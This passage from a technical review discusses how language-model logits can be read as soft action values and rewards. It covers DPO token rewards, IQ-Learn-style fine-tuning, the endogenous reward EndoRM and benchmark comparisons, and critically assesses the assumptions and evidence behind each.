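Minimising this loss fits the model's logits to the soft action values of a reward that explains the preferences. Preference data are richer than demonstrations because they include rejected alternatives.

Rafailov and colleagues also extend the one-to-one link between rewards and soft action values to token-level MDPs without a discount factor. Every language model, like every classifier, therefore has the optimal action values for some reward. This is only weak evidence about the model's aims. The preferences add information, but only about total reward. For example, if a reader dislikes a false statement, potential shaping can move the penalty from one token to another without changing any predicted preference.

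The researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In one test, they changed the salary in a summary about a job offer from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The altered words stood out in the token rewards. This suggests that comparisons of whole responses can teach a model which words matter, but the evidence is a few examples.

They also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. They show that, for a DPO model, this is equivalent to searching for high reward with a value function. Keeping five texts instead of one raised the win rate, the share of the model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries, by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimising the learned reward.

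### Next-token training with a penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. With the values rescaled, their objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the usual maximum-likelihood loss for next-token prediction. The second penalises the squared implied reward, written as a temporal difference between the values of successive states. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty ties the level of the logits in each state to the level in the next, and so on to the end of the text, where the value is zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that this level can be far off when fine-tuning begins, because earlier training did not constrain it.

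As with RCAL on expert data alone, a model could reduce both terms to zero by memorising the reference texts, so any protection against overfitting must come from how the network generalises.

In practice, the method protected against overfitting on the smallest subsets of a news-summarisation data set, where maximum likelihood got worse as training continued and the penalised version did not. The main experiments used T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters for news summaries and school mathematics, and a small PaLM 2 model for mathematics, Reddit summaries and English-to-German translation. On the T5 tasks, quality improved slightly, and diversity, measured by how little a model's outputs resemble each other, improved more. In translation, the offline setting that did best on development data raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

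Training is modestly slower. For the largest T5 model, an update took 1,355 milliseconds instead of 1,031. Adding the model's own samples to training increased diversity further but barely improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that only adds tokens cannot undo a mistake, so it has little to learn about recovering from one.

The table gives rank correlations between the implied reward of generated texts and standard quality scores, both for models trained partly on their own samples and for models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

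| Task | Quality score | With the penalty | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Word overlap with the reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | Correct answer, using a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first two scores measure resemblance to a reference text, so a reward for copying the expert could also correlate with them. The correlation is much weaker in mathematics, where the score depends on whether the answer is correct. In the last column, the implied reward of an ordinary model is almost uncorrelated with quality in this test. However, the correlations cover responses to many different prompts, so the free number for each prompt may have hidden a useful ranking of responses to the same prompt.

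### A reward from an existing model

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) take the reward from a language model's existing logits, with no extra training. IQ-Learn's objective without its reward penalty is the next-token loss, so the logits of a model trained on that loss already solve that objective. Li and colleagues put these logits into the soft inverse Bellman equation and call the result the endogenous reward.

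If the end of a response has zero value, the response's total reward is its log probability plus the value of the prompt. The more often a kind of response appears in the training data, the higher its reward tends to be. This makes sense if the writers follow logit choice with soft values, because their most frequent response to a prompt is then also their best. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the method's assumptions. Internet text has many authors with different aims, and a common misconception may appear more often than its correction and so receive a higher reward.

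Li and colleagues prove two bounds under this assumption. One is that the predicted preference between two responses differs from the true one by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the response length, $\alpha$ is the scale of logit choice, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the model's log probability for any token in any context. For a response of 1,000 tokens with $\alpha=1$, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.002, which is implausible for rare tokens.

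The second theorem bounds how far a model falls short of the expert under the true reward. The bound grows with $H^2\varepsilon$ for the original model and with $H\varepsilon$ after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that the trained model is better.

The trained model in the theorem maximises the reward without an entropy bonus, so it always gives the most probable response to each prompt. With a matching bonus, the original model would already be optimal and training would change nothing. Any improvement therefore comes from concentrating on responses to which the original model already assigns high probability. Li and colleagues point out that repeating the process brings no further gain, and warn that it could amplify biases in the original model.

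### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues tested their scoring method, EndoRM, on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. Zhou and Li (2026) later tested it in *RMGAP* on 1,097 sets of four responses written in different styles, with prompts that each suit only one of the four. Yi-Chen Li worked on both papers, so the second test is not an independent replication. EndoRM and the generative verifier in the table use the same 7-billion-parameter model. The verifier's reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good.

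| Scoring method | RM-Bench | RMGAP, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 70.2% | 61.3% |
| Generative verifier | 64.6% | 66.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on preferences | 70.1% | 64.7% |

EndoRM's score on RM-Bench is impressive for a method that needs no preference data, though its 0.1-point lead over a trained reward model is negligible. The score depends on chat, where EndoRM reached 84.7%. In mathematics and code it scored 56.7% and 53.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On RMGAP, asking the model about a response worked better than using the response's probability, and the best trained reward model reached 70.0%.

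The version of EndoRM used in the experiments also differs from the theory. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight because early tokens influence later ones. The state values then no longer cancel, as the last column of the Paris table shows, so the free numbers affect the score. Two models that assign identical probabilities to every text could therefore rank the same responses differently.

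The weighting matters even more in their reinforcement-learning test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Each token counted 5% less than the one before, so the first 50 tokens of a long solution carried about 92% of the total weight, and the answer usually appears later. This reward is therefore unlikely to have taught the model to recognise correct answers. Part of the improvement may come from staying on task, since in the printed example the original model drifts into Python code and nonsense, while the trained model gives a short solution.

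A reward based on probability also depends on exact wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the reward that DPO uses, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal representation of the text. Both used the same preference data and the same six starting models. The DPO reward was less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

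Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to individual tokens. Raising the reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. They rule out the explanation that such a model must learn to write good answers before it can judge them, because their model recognised correct solutions to a graph puzzle 99.3% of the time without producing any. These results do not apply directly to EndoRM, which has no preference training, but EndoRM also scores the exact words of a response.

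### What would make logits count as values

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) extend the reading of logits as action values from DPO to fine-tuning on demonstrations. They write each logit as an action value plus an unknown $C(s)$ that depends only on the state. To compare states, they explicitly assume that $C$ usually differs less between two states than the true values do. They support this assumption by showing that different models judge states similarly, but this evidence is indirect because models trained on similar text could also have similar values of $C$.

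Next-token training gives no reason to expect this assumption to hold. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) trained the same spare number as an energy function that scores text, and reported more coherent output. The number can therefore carry useful information, but its meaning depends on the training objective.

A selection rule can also make the recovered reward unique. *LC-ERD* (2026) builds on the endogenous reward and picks the smallest reward, by a measure of overall size, that explains the data. But the text provides no evidence that the people who wrote it had the smallest such reward.

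Other researchers learn values or rewards separately from the original logits. *Q-SFT* (2024), a forward reinforcement learning method for language models, notes that earlier methods had to add new output layers because learning values is very different from predicting the next token. *rePIRL* uses inverse reinforcement learning to train a separate reward for the steps of a model's reasoning, and makes few assumptions about the expert.

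*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a language model trained on human feedback as the expert, to find out what that training rewarded. It fits a separate reward to the model's outputs with a large-margin loss that ranks non-toxic text above toxic text.
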